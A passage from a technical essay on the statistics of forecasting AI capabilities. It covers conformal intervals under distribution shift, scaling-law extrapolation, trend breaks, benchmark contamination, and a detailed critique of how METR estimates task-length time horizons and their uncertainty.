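Suppose a developer has 100 calibration runs, of which 10 are large, and 90% of future runs will be large. Each large run gets a weight ratio of 0.9/0.1 = 9 and each small one gets 0.1/0.9 = 0.11, so the effective number of runs is about 12. For a new large run, $p_*$ is 9/109, or 8.3%. The calibration errors hold the remaining 91.7% of the weight, which is just enough for a finite 90% interval.

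If none of the 100 runs had been large, the ratio for a large run would be 0.9 divided by zero. As the share of large runs in the old data approaches zero, the new run receives all the weight and the interval becomes infinite at every coverage level. The theorem excludes this case by requiring that new cases fall only where old ones could have fallen. A forecast at ten times the largest compute is meant to go beyond the old data, so it violates this requirement.

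An analyst could still get finite weights by fitting a smooth distribution to the old compute levels and extending its tail, but the weights would then depend on the assumed tail. The textbook *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) assumes that the analyst knows the ratio and that the relationship between inputs and outcomes hasn't changed. The second assumption can also fail when developers change how they train their models.

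### How much coverage a violation can cost

In a later paper, *Conformal Prediction Beyond Exchangeability* (Barber, Candès and colleagues, 2022), the team behind jackknife+ asked how badly conformal intervals can fail when the data are not exchangeable. Let *R* be the list of all *n* + 1 errors, including the new one, and let $R^{(i)}$ be the same list after the new error and the *i*-th have traded places. Then

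$$\text{loss of coverage} \;\le\; \frac{\sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i\, d_{\mathrm{TV}}\big(R, R^{(i)}\big)}{1 + \sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i},$$

where the analyst chooses weights $w_i$ between 0 and 1 in advance. The total variation distance $d_{\mathrm{TV}}$ is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. It runs from 0 to 1. If the errors are exchangeable, trading places changes nothing, every distance is 0 and no coverage is lost.

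A weaker version of the bound compares whole data points instead of errors. It is useless for a run with record compute, because compute alone is enough to identify the new point. Every distance is then 1, and with equal weights the bound allows a coverage loss of nearly 100%.

The version of the bound for errors can be more informative, but it still guarantees useful coverage only when the shift is small. When the errors are independent, each distance in the formula is at most $2d - d^2$, where *d* is the distance between the distributions of the two errors. If the new error has twice the standard deviation of the old ones, as in the earlier example, *d* is 0.32 and $2d - d^2$ is 0.54. With 100 calibration runs, the bound then guarantees only 36% coverage from a nominal 90% interval, although the actual coverage is about 59%. To guarantee at least 85%, the new standard deviation could be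 only about 5% larger than the old one, and an analyst can't check that from the calibration errors.

Barber and colleagues' weights help when conditions drift gradually. An analyst gives less weight to older errors, for example by multiplying the weight by a constant $\rho$ below 1 for each step back in time. On Australian electricity-use data, the coverage of ordinary conformal intervals fell far below 90% for a long stretch, while that of the weighted intervals stayed close to 90%.

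Data on AI models are usually too scarce for much of this. In the weighted method the new case has a weight of 1, so a finite 90% interval needs calibration weights that add up to at least 9. With $\rho$ = 0.9 the sum never reaches 9, however many models there are. With 20 models and $\rho$ = 0.95 it is 12.2, which is enough, but the oldest model then still has more than a third of the weight of the newest. The method also relies on the next system resembling the latest ones, and a run with ten times more compute may differ greatly from even those.

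### A conformal guarantee for scaling laws

*Conformalized Scaling Laws* (Bukkapatnam and Karuturi, ICML 2026) adds a split conformal step to a fitted scaling law. It measures errors on a logarithmic scale, so the interval's width is proportional to the forecast. If the forecast loss is 2.10 and the relevant calibration error is 0.02, the interval runs from 2.06 to 2.14.

In a test on synthetic data resembling results from Pythia, a family of open language models, nominal 95% intervals from ordinary least squares had 61.3% coverage beyond the calibration range. Nominal 90% conformal intervals had 89.7% coverage there.

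Bukkapatnam and Karuturi say they proved that their intervals have valid coverage for any scaling law, without assumptions about the distribution of the data. That can't be true beyond the calibration range unless the new errors resemble the calibration errors. Two curves can agree at every measured scale and then diverge. The method gives the same interval for both, so if the curves end up further apart than the interval's width, the interval can't contain both losses.

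The 89.7% therefore mostly reflects how the synthetic data behave. If the simulation adds the same relative noise at every scale to a curve that the fitted law can match, the errors are nearly exchangeable and the conformal intervals should work. Real training runs are not guaranteed to meet these conditions.

The least-squares figure is a joint coverage, so it should be read with care. If this means that every held-out loss must fall inside its interval, correct 95% intervals for ten independent losses would do so only 60% of the time. If the intervals are confidence intervals rather than prediction intervals, they would cover too little even without extrapolation. The paper also says that least-squares intervals cover too little whenever the extrapolation distance exceeds the scale of the residuals. This isn't true in general of textbook prediction intervals, which have exact coverage at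 any distance if the line is right and the noise is normal with constant variance.

### Calibrating on past extrapolations

Bryant and Liu, whose eight-parameter formula appeared earlier, use a method better suited to the problem. They calibrate conformal bands on nested subsets of the training runs, ordered along the axis of extrapolation. For extrapolation in compute, this is an expanding-window backtest with compute cutoffs instead of dates. The analyst pools the log-scale errors from all the cutoffs and uses their conformal quantile as the half-width of a band around the forecast from all the runs. Every calibration error then comes from predicting outside the fitted range, as the error in the real forecast will.

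Bryant and Liu's tests show how much the choice of held-out runs matters. The table gives typical errors in the logarithm of the loss for six of their nine data sets, first under random five-fold cross-validation and then when the runs with the most compute are held out.

| Data set | Eight-parameter law, random folds | Eight-parameter law, most compute | Chinchilla law, random folds | Chinchilla law, most compute |
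|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 0.130 | 0.127 | 0.230 | 0.331 |
| Simulated flow through porous material | 0.118 | 0.169 | 0.273 | 0.322 |
| TinyStories | 0.076 | 0.183 | 0.138 | 0.167 |
| Original Chinchilla runs | 0.028 | 0.008 | 0.017 | 0.023 |
| Language models trained on repeated data | 0.130 | 0.060 | 0.204 | 0.093 |
| Farseer runs | 0.003 | 0.005 | 0.009 | 0.022 |

The error on the runs with the most compute was larger than the random-fold error on eight of the nine data sets for the Chinchilla law, but on only five for the eight-parameter law. Random folds understated the eight-parameter law's error by a factor of 2.4 on TinyStories but overstated it by a factor of 2.2 on the repeated-data runs, probably because the random folds there include small data sets that the models saw thousands of times, and those runs are hard to predict. Multiplying random-fold errors by a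 fixed safety factor would therefore make some intervals too narrow and others too wide. The 0.028 for the original Chinchilla runs is very uncertain, with a bootstrap range of 0.005 to 0.090.

Errors from one extrapolation can also be a poor guide to errors in the next. Bryant and Liu used the Farseer runs to predict the losses of seven larger models, each with two to six times the compute of any run in the fit. The Chinchilla law's average error was 0.020, close to the 0.022 in the table. The eight-parameter law's was 0.038, more than seven times the 0.005 in the table, and its predictions were too low for all seven models. The comparison is rough because the seven losses are training losses, while the table's Farseer figures come from separate validation text. But a band calibrated on the earlier errors would have worked fairly well for the Chinchilla law and failed badly for the eight-parameter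 law, which had looked four times more accurate.

The floor was again the cause. It was 0.32 under the eight-parameter law and 1.47 under the Chinchilla law, while the seven models had losses of about 1.8. Bryant and Liu then added a penalty for floors more than a third below the lowest observed loss, which reduced the average error to 0.017. They designed the penalty after seeing the failure, so 0.017 is probably slightly too low as an estimate of the next error. The same penalty cut the error on TinyStories from 0.184 to 0.042 without retuning, which is better evidence that it works.

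### What has to hold instead

A band calibrated this way has its nominal coverage if the error of the next extrapolation is exchangeable with the errors the same method made at earlier cutoffs. The new model no longer has to resemble the old ones.

This is more plausible when the past extrapolations covered similar distances. If they were shorter, the analyst can divide each error by the spread expected at its distance, rank the results, and then multiply by the spread expected at the new forecast's distance. In the six-model example, the backtest gave six errors, the largest being 3.0 points. Ranking the raw errors gives an 86% interval of 60.1 to 66.1% at ten times the largest compute, and the same width at every other distance. Scaling them with the earlier rule for $s(d)$ gives 59.3 to 67.0% there and 69.4 to 81.5% at a hundred times the largest compute. Scaling is more sensible, but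 it also assumes that the rule for $s(d)$ holds, and that rule came from the same six errors.

The 86% is also too high, because the six errors overlap. More runs at the old scales can't show whether the assumption holds at the new one. *Uncertainty in Physics and AI* (Haußmann, Winterhalder and Ubiali, 2026) likewise treats a shift between the training and test domains as a separate source of error that more data from the original domain doesn't remove.

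A developer with too few errors can use other model families, counting each family's extrapolation from its small models to its largest as one case. Nine earlier families would be enough for a 90% interval on the tenth, with a half-width equal to the largest of the nine errors. Dependence between models in the same family doesn't invalidate the interval, because each family counts only once. However, the tenth family must be like a random draw from the same pool, which is doubtful if the developer is building it to test a new training method.

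## When new AI systems differ from the old ones

A new training method may change how scores depend on compute. If it does, errors measured on earlier systems no longer describe the new one. More computation at answer time, better tools around the model, benchmark saturation and leaked test questions can have the same effect. Splitting past data can reveal such a change only if the data include systems from before and after it and record which are which, so no split can reveal a change before the first system that has it.

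### New training methods

Since 2024, developers have relied more on reinforcement learning to produce reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer. According to Epoch AI's *Frontier AI capabilities accelerated*, the best score on Epoch's capabilities index, which combines many benchmarks, rose by about 8 points a year before April 2024 and about 15 points a year afterwards. Extending the earlier trend from April 2024 would have given a forecast about 10 points too low by late 2025, and every refit would have missed by a similar amount.

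The change in trend is clearer than its cause. Epoch AI found that the frontier has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, compared with 6 for non-reasoning models. But the LessWrong discussion *I'm confused by the change in the METR trend* points out that the faster trend in METR's data began around February or March 2024 and already included several non-reasoning models. Splitting the data by date can show that the slope changed but not why, and forecasters need to know why to judge whether the new slope will last.

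A change in trend takes time to detect. *TasteVal* (2026), a test of AI systems' skill at planning research experiments, looked for a break in its main measure at every release date that left at least three models on each side, so it couldn't find a break until three models had followed it. It found one in December 2025, when the doubling time fell from 14.0 months to 3.0 months (95% confidence interval 1.7 to 5.0). Treating the break date as known narrows the interval to 2.3 to 4.8 months, but this ignores uncertainty about the date. Because the search picks the date with the strongest evidence, a standard test for a known date would also overstate the break's significance.

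Cross-validation is useful for deciding whether a break has already happened, but much less useful for predicting what comes next. In Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?*, researchers compared candidate curves by how well they predicted data left out of the fit. Three of four measures showed strong evidence of acceleration, and two separate straight lines did best on those three. *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (2026) models the gains from reasoning as a separate curve that levels off, and projects a plateau where METR's trend keeps rising. The two projections were similar until about July 2026, so the data available when the paper appeared in February could hardly have distinguished them. According to the paper, the question becomes whether to expect another breakthrough as large as reasoning. Past breakthroughs give a rough idea of how often they happen, but there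 have been too few to set the width of an uncertainty interval.

### Computation, tools and tests

A model can also score higher by using more computation on each answer. *The Growing Pains of Frontier Models* (Amin, 2026) fitted a line relating models' SWE-bench scores to their scores on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. Extra computation at answer time shifted a model's position relative to that line by 7.8 points without any retraining. An analyst could have found this shift by holding out the high-effort results, provided the data covered the same models at several levels of effort and didn't record only training compute.

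Often even an estimate of training compute is missing. Costa (2026), in *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem*, found no compute estimate for 19 of 27 closed systems, including every closed release from 2026 in the sample. Only seven systems had both a compute estimate and a METR time horizon, which leaves very few to split into folds for cross-validation.

Scaffolds raise a similar problem. If the same models have run with both a simple scaffold and a better one, splitting the data by scaffold shows how much the better one adds. But *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* notes that scores collected from outside sources generally don't use the same scaffold for every model, so the effects of model and scaffold are hard to separate. A scaffold's effect can also change as models improve, as it did in Apollo Research's SWE-bench forecast, and a correction estimated from older data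 would then be wrong.

With saturation, forecasters at least know in advance that no score can exceed 100%, but faulty questions can make the real ceiling lower, and early data won't show where it is. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* examined successive periods of results from an older version of the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of open models. The best scores on some benchmarks rose sharply between the first two periods, and by the third, all six benchmarks had saturated. A forecaster who held out the second period to test a forecast would have seen fast progress and no sign that it was about to stop.

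When researchers replace a benchmark, forecasters have to join the old series to the new one. Costa compared versions 1.0 and 1.1 of METR's time horizon on the seven systems measured with both and found a slope of 1.206 on a logarithmic scale (95% confidence interval 1.021 to 1.390). At that slope, a tenfold difference on the old version becomes a 16-fold difference on the new one. An analyst who joined the two series without adjustment would mistake part of the 16-fold difference for faster progress.

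Leaked questions raise the scores of models trained on them, and random folds usually contain both affected and unaffected models. Comparing models from before and after a test's publication is more informative. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* did this for AIME 2025, a mathematics competition, using the regression

$$\operatorname{logit}(y_i) = \alpha + \beta\,\operatorname{logit}(m_i) + \gamma\, p_i ,$$

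where $y_i$ is model *i*'s AIME score, $m_i$ its score on an older mathematics test, and $p_i$ is 1 for models released after the AIME questions came out and 0 for the others. Leakage should make $\gamma$ positive. Across 90 models the estimate was positive but not statistically significant (*p* = 0.15), so modest leakage remains possible. All 90 models came out after the older test, so this comparison can't show whether that test had leaked.

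### Predicting strong models from weak ones

In *How Benchmark Prediction from Fewer Data Misses the Mark*, Zhang, Dorner and Hardt (2025) measured how well methods that work among similar models perform on better models. With these methods, a developer saves money on testing by running a new model on only 50 questions and estimating its score on the whole benchmark, using other models' full results to learn how those 50 questions relate to the rest.

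The researchers compared 11 methods on 19 benchmarks, with full results for at least 84 models on each. In one test, the methods used full results from a random three quarters of the models to estimate the scores of the others. In a second test, they used full results from the lowest-scoring half to estimate the scores of the top 30%. The researchers ran each test 100 times. The table gives the average error in percentage points for five of the methods.

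| Method | Similar models | Better models |
|---|---|---|
| Average score on 50 random questions | 4.8 | 4.6 |
| Regression on 50 random questions | 2.9 | 13.6 |
| Regression on the best of 10,000 random sets of questions | 2.7 | 12.8 |
| GP-IRT, the best earlier method | 3.3 | 4.7 |
| Augmented inverse-propensity weighting | 3.3 | 4.0 |

The method in the third row used cross-validation on the source models to choose its 50 questions. It had the lowest error in the first test, where the new models were similar to the source models, at 42% below the plain average's. In the second test, where the new models were better than the source models, its error was 185% above the plain average's, and it was less accurate than the plain average on all 19 benchmarks.

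As a simplified example, suppose the source models' true scores have a standard deviation of 10 points, and a score based on 50 questions has noise of about 7 points. The best regression then predicts a true score only two thirds of the way from the source models' average to the observed score, because part of any unusual result is luck. For models similar to the source models, this cuts the typical error from 7.1 to 5.8 points. But if a new model's true score is 30 points above the average, the regression will on average predict only 20 points above, and cross-validation on the source models can't reveal this 10-point error.

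Augmented inverse-propensity weighting partly repairs this. In general, the technique gives each sampled item a weight of one over its chance of selection, and here all questions have the same chance. For each new model, the method uses the 50 answers to fit a predictor of whether the model will get a question right, based on how the source models did on it. With *n* sampled questions out of *N*, the estimate is

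$$\bar s_{\text{sampled}} + \frac{N-n}{N}\left(\bar p_{\text{rest}} - \bar p_{\text{sampled}}\right),$$

where $\bar s$ is the model's actual average score and $\bar p$ the average predicted score. The second term corrects for a sample that happens to be easier or harder than the rest. Say a model gets 70% on 50 of 1,000 questions, and the predictor expected 66% on those and 62% on the others. The estimate is then 70 − 0.95 × 4, or 66.2%. If the predictor were ten points too low on every question, the error would cancel and the estimate would stay the same.

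For better models, this method still beat the plain average on 18 of the 19 benchmarks, but its advantage was 12.6%, down from 30.4% among similar models. With 200 questions, the advantage was only 2.3%. Doubling the number of questions reduced the error more than weighting did. The plain average of 100 questions had an error of 3.1 points for better models, compared with 4.0 for the weighted method with 50. Zhang and colleagues say that doubling the questions also beats every method among similar models, but their own averages contradict this, with an error of 3.3 points for the plain average of 100 questions and 2.7 for the best method with 50.

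The repair works because it starts from the new model's own answers, which a forecaster of an untrained model doesn't have.

### How often individual tasks follow a simple trend

*Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) examined whether scores on particular tasks improve predictably as training loss falls. Of 46 tasks from an earlier study, only 18 (39%) had scores that stayed close to a straight line after a simple transformation of the loss. On the others, scores either got worse with scale, rose and then fell, varied too much to show a clear pattern, showed no trend, or improved suddenly.

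Small changes in the setup altered the trend. On CoQA, a test of answering questions in a conversation, one set of training data looked better when the researchers measured the loss on web text, and another when they measured it on code. They also compared ten tasks that appeared in two studies and found different trends in three. Scores on CommonsenseQA rose and fell in one study but improved steadily in the other; the two differed in the number of answer choices, among other things. BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, showed no trend in one study because that study's models covered too narrow a range of losses.

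Holding out the largest models would expose some of these irregular trends, but only if the trends begin within the measured range. No split of one study's data could show how results would change with a different number of answer choices.

The 39% depends on which tasks and models a study includes, so it isn't a general success rate for forecasts. Krajewski and colleagues used only one training recipe, and their forecasts missed by an average of only 2.0 points across twelve benchmarks. Some of the irregular tasks might also look regular with a wider range of models, as BoolQ did. Lourie and colleagues recommend checking for a trend in one's own setting before relying on it, which seems reasonable given both results.

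### Limits that stayed stable

*Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* provides some of the best evidence that a relationship found in older models can hold for newer ones. It estimates the highest score that developers can reliably reach with a given amount of training compute, after fine-tuning and similar work on the trained model. It uses the 98th percentile of scores at each compute level, so a few lucky or suspicious scores have little effect on the estimate. For example, one model built on Llama 3.2 1B, with "Benchmaxx" in its name, scored 48% on a hard mathematics test, while the next best model on the same base scored 8%.

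The researchers divided the newer Open LLM Leaderboard into four periods, the first ending in June 2024 and the last in March 2025. They fitted a sigmoid to each of the first three periods to estimate an upper limit that 98% of models should score at or below, then tested it on the next period. On four of the six benchmarks, covering knowledge, science and several kinds of reasoning, the actual share of new models at or below the limit was within 2 percentage points of 98%. Averaged over all six, the error was 1.8 points in the period used for fitting and 2.2 points in the next. The error on the old data was therefore a fairly good guide to the error on the new data.

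Splitting by date also changed which formula looked best. A formula with a separate constant for each band of compute had an error of 1.7 points in its own period, slightly less than the sigmoid's, but 2.8 points in the next. Using random splits within a period to tune two settings of the fitting procedure hardly changed predictions for the next period.

Mathematics was the main exception, because the limit on MATH Lvl 5, a hard math test, kept rising. For models with 13 billion parameters, the estimated limit rose from 3% at the start of the data to 94% at the end. On MMLU-Pro, a test that depends more on knowledge, it rose from 15% to 52%. Part of both increases may come from training models of the same size on more data, which takes more compute. The limit on IFEval, an instruction-following test, also rose at first, but by less.

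These tests were easier than many forecasts. Each covered predictions only one period ahead, and only within the range of compute present in both periods. Many models also shared a base (every period included 113 to 197 versions of Llama 3 8B), so the new models were often closely related to the old ones. Since only 2% of models should exceed the limit, an error of 2 percentage points could mean that twice as many do.

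The researchers also ran a longer test on about 2,400 other models, released up to March 2026, a year after the leaderboard closed. The old limits again held as upper bounds, with exceptions mainly in mathematics. This is good evidence against a general jump in what open models can do at a given level of compute, although upper bounds that were too high would also have held.

Stability on four benchmarks doesn't imply stability on the other two. An average over all six would have hidden much of the rise in mathematics, where new training methods probably mattered most.

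### Human forecasts and what happened

Benjamin Todd, a writer on AI, reviewed 18 months of forecasts in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (October 2026) and concluded that most people, including Todd, had expected too little progress. In August 2025, as part of a forecasting panel, Todd predicted that the best score on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, would be 32% at the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030. The best score was already 40% at the end of 2025 and reached 94% by September 2026. Todd also predicted a score of 23% on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark, by the end of 2026, but models had reached 53% by the end of 2025.

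Other forecasts were more accurate. By Todd's count, three of the panel forecasts were within the stated intervals or on course to be, and two were much too low. Todd also correctly expected no large effects on GDP or employment by now. In the survey of 421 people mentioned earlier, the median forecast for FrontierMath at the end of 2025 was 40%, and the result was 40.7%, according to Epoch AI. For OSWorld, a test of simple computer tasks, the median forecast was 60% and the result was 72.6%.

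These forecasts were human judgements, so their misses don't measure the error of any fitted curve. Todd gives two reasons for the misses. In early 2025 it was unclear whether the faster trend that began in 2024 would continue, and Todd's forecasts were often halfway between the old trend and the new one. The midpoint is a defensible central estimate, but a sound interval would have had to include both trends. Todd also misjudged how scores rise when progress is steady. Going from 2% to 4% is a step of 0.71 in log-odds, which is closer to going from 10% to 20% (0.81) than from 10% to 12% (0.20).

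A purely statistical forecast would have avoided the second mistake but not the first. The best FrontierMath score around the start of 2025 was 2%, or 24% if we include OpenAI's newly announced o3. A forecaster in January 2026 could have drawn a straight line in log-odds from the starting score to the 40.7% at the end of 2025 and extended it by a year. The line gives 96% for the end of 2026 if it starts from 2%, and 60% if it starts from 24%. The first forecast is much closer to what happened, but the forecaster would have had little basis for choosing it, and a line through two points leaves no residuals for estimating its error.

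Some questions have no series of past results to extrapolate. In a December 2024 survey of over 1,000 AI researchers, the median estimate for when AI would solve an open mathematics problem like the Millennium Prize problems was about 2054. In September 2026, OpenAI published an AI-generated solution to one of them, the Navier–Stokes problem. Todd had given AI a 7% chance of solving such a problem by the end of 2027. AI had never solved one before, so cross-validation would have had no successes to use.

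### Warnings based on distance from the data

Ensembles can be confident far from their training data, so researchers in several fields have looked for a separate warning. Ecologists face this problem when they use measurements from a few places to map a whole continent. Meyer and Pebesma (2021), in *Predicting into unknown space?*, proposed marking out an "area of applicability", meaning the cases for which the cross-validation error should hold on average. The method works like this:

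1. Rescale each input to a standard deviation of 1, then multiply it by its importance in the fitted model.
2. Measure the distance from the new case to the nearest training case, and divide it by the average distance between training cases. The result is the dissimilarity index.
3. Calculate the same index for each training case, using the nearest training case in a different cross-validation fold.
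4. Drop the outliers and take the largest remaining value as a threshold. A new case with a higher index is outside the area.

Meyer and Pebesma tested this on 972 simulated mapping problems, in which they knew the true values everywhere. Prediction errors inside the area matched the cross-validation error on average, but errors outside it were considerably larger. In one example, the typical error was 0.08 in cross-validation, 0.07 inside the area and 0.44 outside. The spread of the ensemble's predictions did not follow the true errors, whereas the index correlated with them at 0.71.

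In the six-model example, the only input is the logarithm of compute. With the original folds, every model has a neighbour one step away in a different fold, so the threshold is one step. A model with 3.2 times the largest compute is just inside the area, but the target, with ten times the largest compute, is outside it. This warning is correct, because the average held-out error of 1.05 points understated the error of that forecast.

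The threshold depends on the folds. If the developer leaves out neighbouring pairs instead, the first and last models are two steps from the nearest model in a different fold, so the threshold doubles and the target is now just inside it. The average held-out error also rises, to 1.29 points, because the predictions now span longer distances. Meyer and Pebesma use this to relate error to distance, repeating cross-validation with folds that are further and further apart. As with a backtest, this works only up to the largest distance the data can provide. In their simulations, the estimated errors explained on average only 21% of the variation in the true errors inside the area. A later version of their software, described in *The CAST package for training and assessment of spatial prediction models* (2024), also counts how many training points lie near each new case, because a single nearby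 point is weak support.

The index uses only the inputs, so it can't detect a change in how the outcome depends on them. Suppose a developer trains a reasoning model with the same compute as the fourth of the six models. Its index is zero, the lowest possible value, but it may score far above the line.

Adding "reasoning training" as an input doesn't solve this automatically. None of the old models had it, so its standard deviation is zero, and the first step, which divides by the standard deviation, is impossible. The fitted model would also give it no importance, because an input that never varies can't help predict anything. An analyst could set the weight by hand, but that requires knowing beforehand that the new method matters. Meyer and Pebesma call the area of applicability a precondition for reliable predictions, not a guarantee, partly because factors missing from the model are also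 missing from the dissimilarity index. A high index doesn't prove that a prediction is wrong either, since the straight line might still hold at ten times the largest compute in the data.

A forecaster can detect a changed relationship only after seeing results from the new systems. If the forecaster's 90% prediction intervals are correct and symmetric, a new model will score above its interval 5% of the time, and two independent models in a row will do so 1 in 400 times. Two such misses would be good evidence that the relationship had changed.

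## A worked case: METR's task-length trend

METR's time-horizon trend is one of the best known in AI forecasting. A model's time horizon is the task length at which it succeeds half the time, with length measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. METR publishes its data and code, so outside statisticians can check the steps from individual task attempts to forecasts for the 2030s.

### From attempts to a horizon

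In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) tested 13 models on about 170 tasks, mostly in software, machine learning and cybersecurity. The shortest took a person about a second and the longest around 30 hours. Each model attempted each task about eight times, and each attempt counted as a success or a failure. The researchers timed skilled people on most of the tasks and used the geometric mean of the times from successful human attempts as each task's length. They estimated the lengths of the remaining tasks.

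For each model, METR fits a logistic curve to the chance of success on a task of length *t*:

$$p(t) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-\beta(\ln h - \ln t)}} = \frac{1}{1+(t/h)^{\beta}} .$$

Here *h* is the 50% time horizon, and $\beta$ sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. METR chooses the values that make the observed successes and failures most likely, after weighting each task by one over the square root of its family's size. A family is a group of similar tasks, such as making crosswords of different sizes, so a family of 16 tasks counts as much as four unrelated tasks.

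In February 2026, METR estimated that Claude Opus 4.6 had a 50% horizon of 12 hours and an 80% horizon of about 70 minutes, which implies a $\beta$ of about 0.6. The curve then predicts an 82% chance of success on a one-hour task and still 37% on a 30-hour task. The suite has no tasks longer than that, so the data can't show at what length the model would stop succeeding.

### What the intervals cover

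METR gets its error bars from a bootstrap with three levels:

1. Draw task families at random with replacement, until there are as many as in the suite.
2. Draw tasks from each of these families in the same way, and then attempts from each task.
3. Recalculate the weights and refit the logistic curve.
4. Repeat (10,000 times in the original paper) and report the 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles of the horizons.

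In late 2025, METR estimated a horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5, with a 95% interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. The interval describes how much the estimate would vary with another sample of tasks of the same kind. It is not the range of task lengths that the model can do, nor a prediction interval for the next model. The upper end is about 11 times the lower, a gap of 3.5 doublings, or about two years of progress at the pace in the original paper. In a note for METR, Thomas Kwa admits to having no idea whether the model's true horizon is 3.5 or 6.5 hours.

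More attempts per task would hardly narrow the interval. On tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. Most of the uncertainty therefore comes from which tasks are in the suite, and the suite has few long ones. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, counts 19 tasks longer than eight hours, 14 of which Claude Opus 4.6 solved at least once.

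That model's interval runs from 5.3 to 66 hours. The upper end is more than twice the length of the longest task, so it comes from extending the logistic curve beyond the data. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, concludes that nobody can tell from such measurements whether the apparent acceleration in early 2026 was real.

The intervals have had one partial check. When METR (2026) introduced a larger task suite, Time Horizon 1.1, it re-estimated the horizons of 14 models, and the new estimates generally lay within the old intervals. This is encouraging but not a strong test, because the two suites share many tasks.

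### The trend line

METR then fits a straight line to the logarithm of the horizon against the release date. In the original data, horizons doubled every 212 days, with a 95% interval of 171 to 249 days. Kwa and colleagues extend the trend to forecast that the horizon will reach one working month (167 hours) between late 2028 and early 2031.

METR trusts the slope more than any single horizon because the errors in the horizons are highly correlated. If the suite contains tasks that are easy for their length, every model's horizon comes out too long. Such shared errors are dangerous in an ensemble because they don't show up in the spread, but here they cancel out of the slope, which is the number METR most wants to know. Even if every horizon were ten times too long, the slope would stay the same and the predicted date of a one-month horizon would move by 3.3 doublings, or just under two years.

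But METR resamples tasks, not models. The interval of 171 to 249 days therefore leaves out the scatter of individual models around the line, and it assumes the line is straight. That assumption may not hold. In the same paper, models from 2024 alone gave a doubling time of 104 days, far outside the interval, although Kwa and colleagues considered the period too short for a robust extrapolation.

### Leaving out whole families

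In a March 2026 analysis for METR, the statistician Alex Barry examined how much the horizons depend on the assumed curve. The logistic curve predicts almost certain success on very short tasks, so a few failures on them flatten the curve and push the 50% point towards longer tasks. When Barry counted every task under 15 minutes as a success, the horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 fell from 12 hours to 9, even though this change improved the model's results.

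Barry fitted 11 alternatives and compared them by leave-one-family-out cross-validation:

1. Take one model and remove all its attempts at the tasks in one family.
2. Fit the curve to the model's other attempts.
3. Predict its success rate on each of the removed tasks, and score the predictions by squared error and by likelihood.
4. Repeat for every family and every model, and combine the scores with the usual family weights.

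Tasks in one family can be so similar, like the near-duplicates in BIG-bench, that a model's results on some of them predict its results on the others. Leaving out the whole family prevents this and tests predictions of how a model will do on a kind of task it hasn't yet attempted, which is what METR wants to know.

A logistic curve with a common slope for all models did best on both measures. Estimating a separate slope for each model apparently adds more noise than information. Several other curves, including METR's own, scored similarly to each other. Yet reasonable methods gave horizons for Claude Opus 4.6 that differed by a factor of about 1.5 at 50% success and 2 at 80%. With the common slope, the 50% horizon is about 8.4 hours instead of 12. These estimates all lie within METR's very wide interval, but for a larger suite with a narrower interval, the choice of curve could matter more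 than the sampling of tasks.

Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, repeated the comparison on 26 models, using five-fold cross-validation that kept each family in a single fold. The common slope again beat separate slopes, on 11 of 12 scores. They then allowed the relationship between task length and difficulty to curve in the same way for every model, and this did better still on all 12. Barry had tried flexible curves without success, probably because each model had its own curve.

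The shared bend shows that tasks of 2 to 30 minutes are about equally hard for AI models. Going from a 3-minute to a 30-minute horizon is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. For some models with horizons between 2 and 30 minutes, the new estimates fall outside METR's 95% intervals.

Cross-validation suits these comparisons well because the omitted families represent other families of the same kind and similar length. It can't show the curve's shape for tasks longer than 30 hours, where Nguyen and Fithian see no reason to expect the roughly linear relationship to continue. Their fits don't use release dates, so better scores on omitted families aren't evidence about future growth either.

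### Errors in every resample

Until March 2026, METR's software included an unintended penalty on steep slopes. Correcting it lowered the horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 from about 14.5 to 12 hours, according to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*. Every bootstrap fit had the same penalty, so resampling could not have exposed the mistake.

Errors in the recorded task lengths are a larger problem. Barry estimates that 80% of individual human times are within a factor of 3 of the task's true length, and that 80% of researchers' estimates are within a factor of 4. METR's bootstrap treats the recorded lengths as exact. Resampling tasks captures some of the random scatter from these errors, but not their systematic effect. The tasks with the longest recorded lengths are disproportionately those whose length METR has overestimated, which probably makes the estimated horizons of the best models too long.

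To estimate the size of the effect, Barry used a method called SIMEX. It adds further noise to the task lengths, measures how the horizon changes, and extends the relationship back to zero noise. If $\lambda$ is the added noise variance relative to what is already there, Barry's fitted relationship is

$$h(\lambda) = h(0)\,e^{\kappa\lambda},$$

and the noise-free horizon is the value at $\lambda = -1$. For Claude Opus 4.6 with METR's curve, $\kappa$ is about 0.45, which reduces the horizon from 12.0 to 7.6 hours. The table gives the results for four curves, in hours. The last column leaves out the tasks that METR has published.

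| Curve | All tasks | Corrected for noise | Corrected, private tasks only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic, separate slopes (METR's) | 12.0 | 7.6 | 5.3 |
| The same, with success capped at 99.5% | 11.2 | 7.1 | 5.2 |
| Logistic, common slope | 8.4 | 7.9 | 5.6 |
| Weibull survival curve | 11.2 | 6.8 | 5.2 |

The correction brings the four curves closer together, which is some reason to take it seriously. But SIMEX is also an extrapolation, because we can add noise to the data but can't directly remove it. In individual simulations, adding about as much noise as the data already contain increased the horizon by anywhere from 0 to 150%. Barry can't rule out a true correction anywhere between 0 and 60%.

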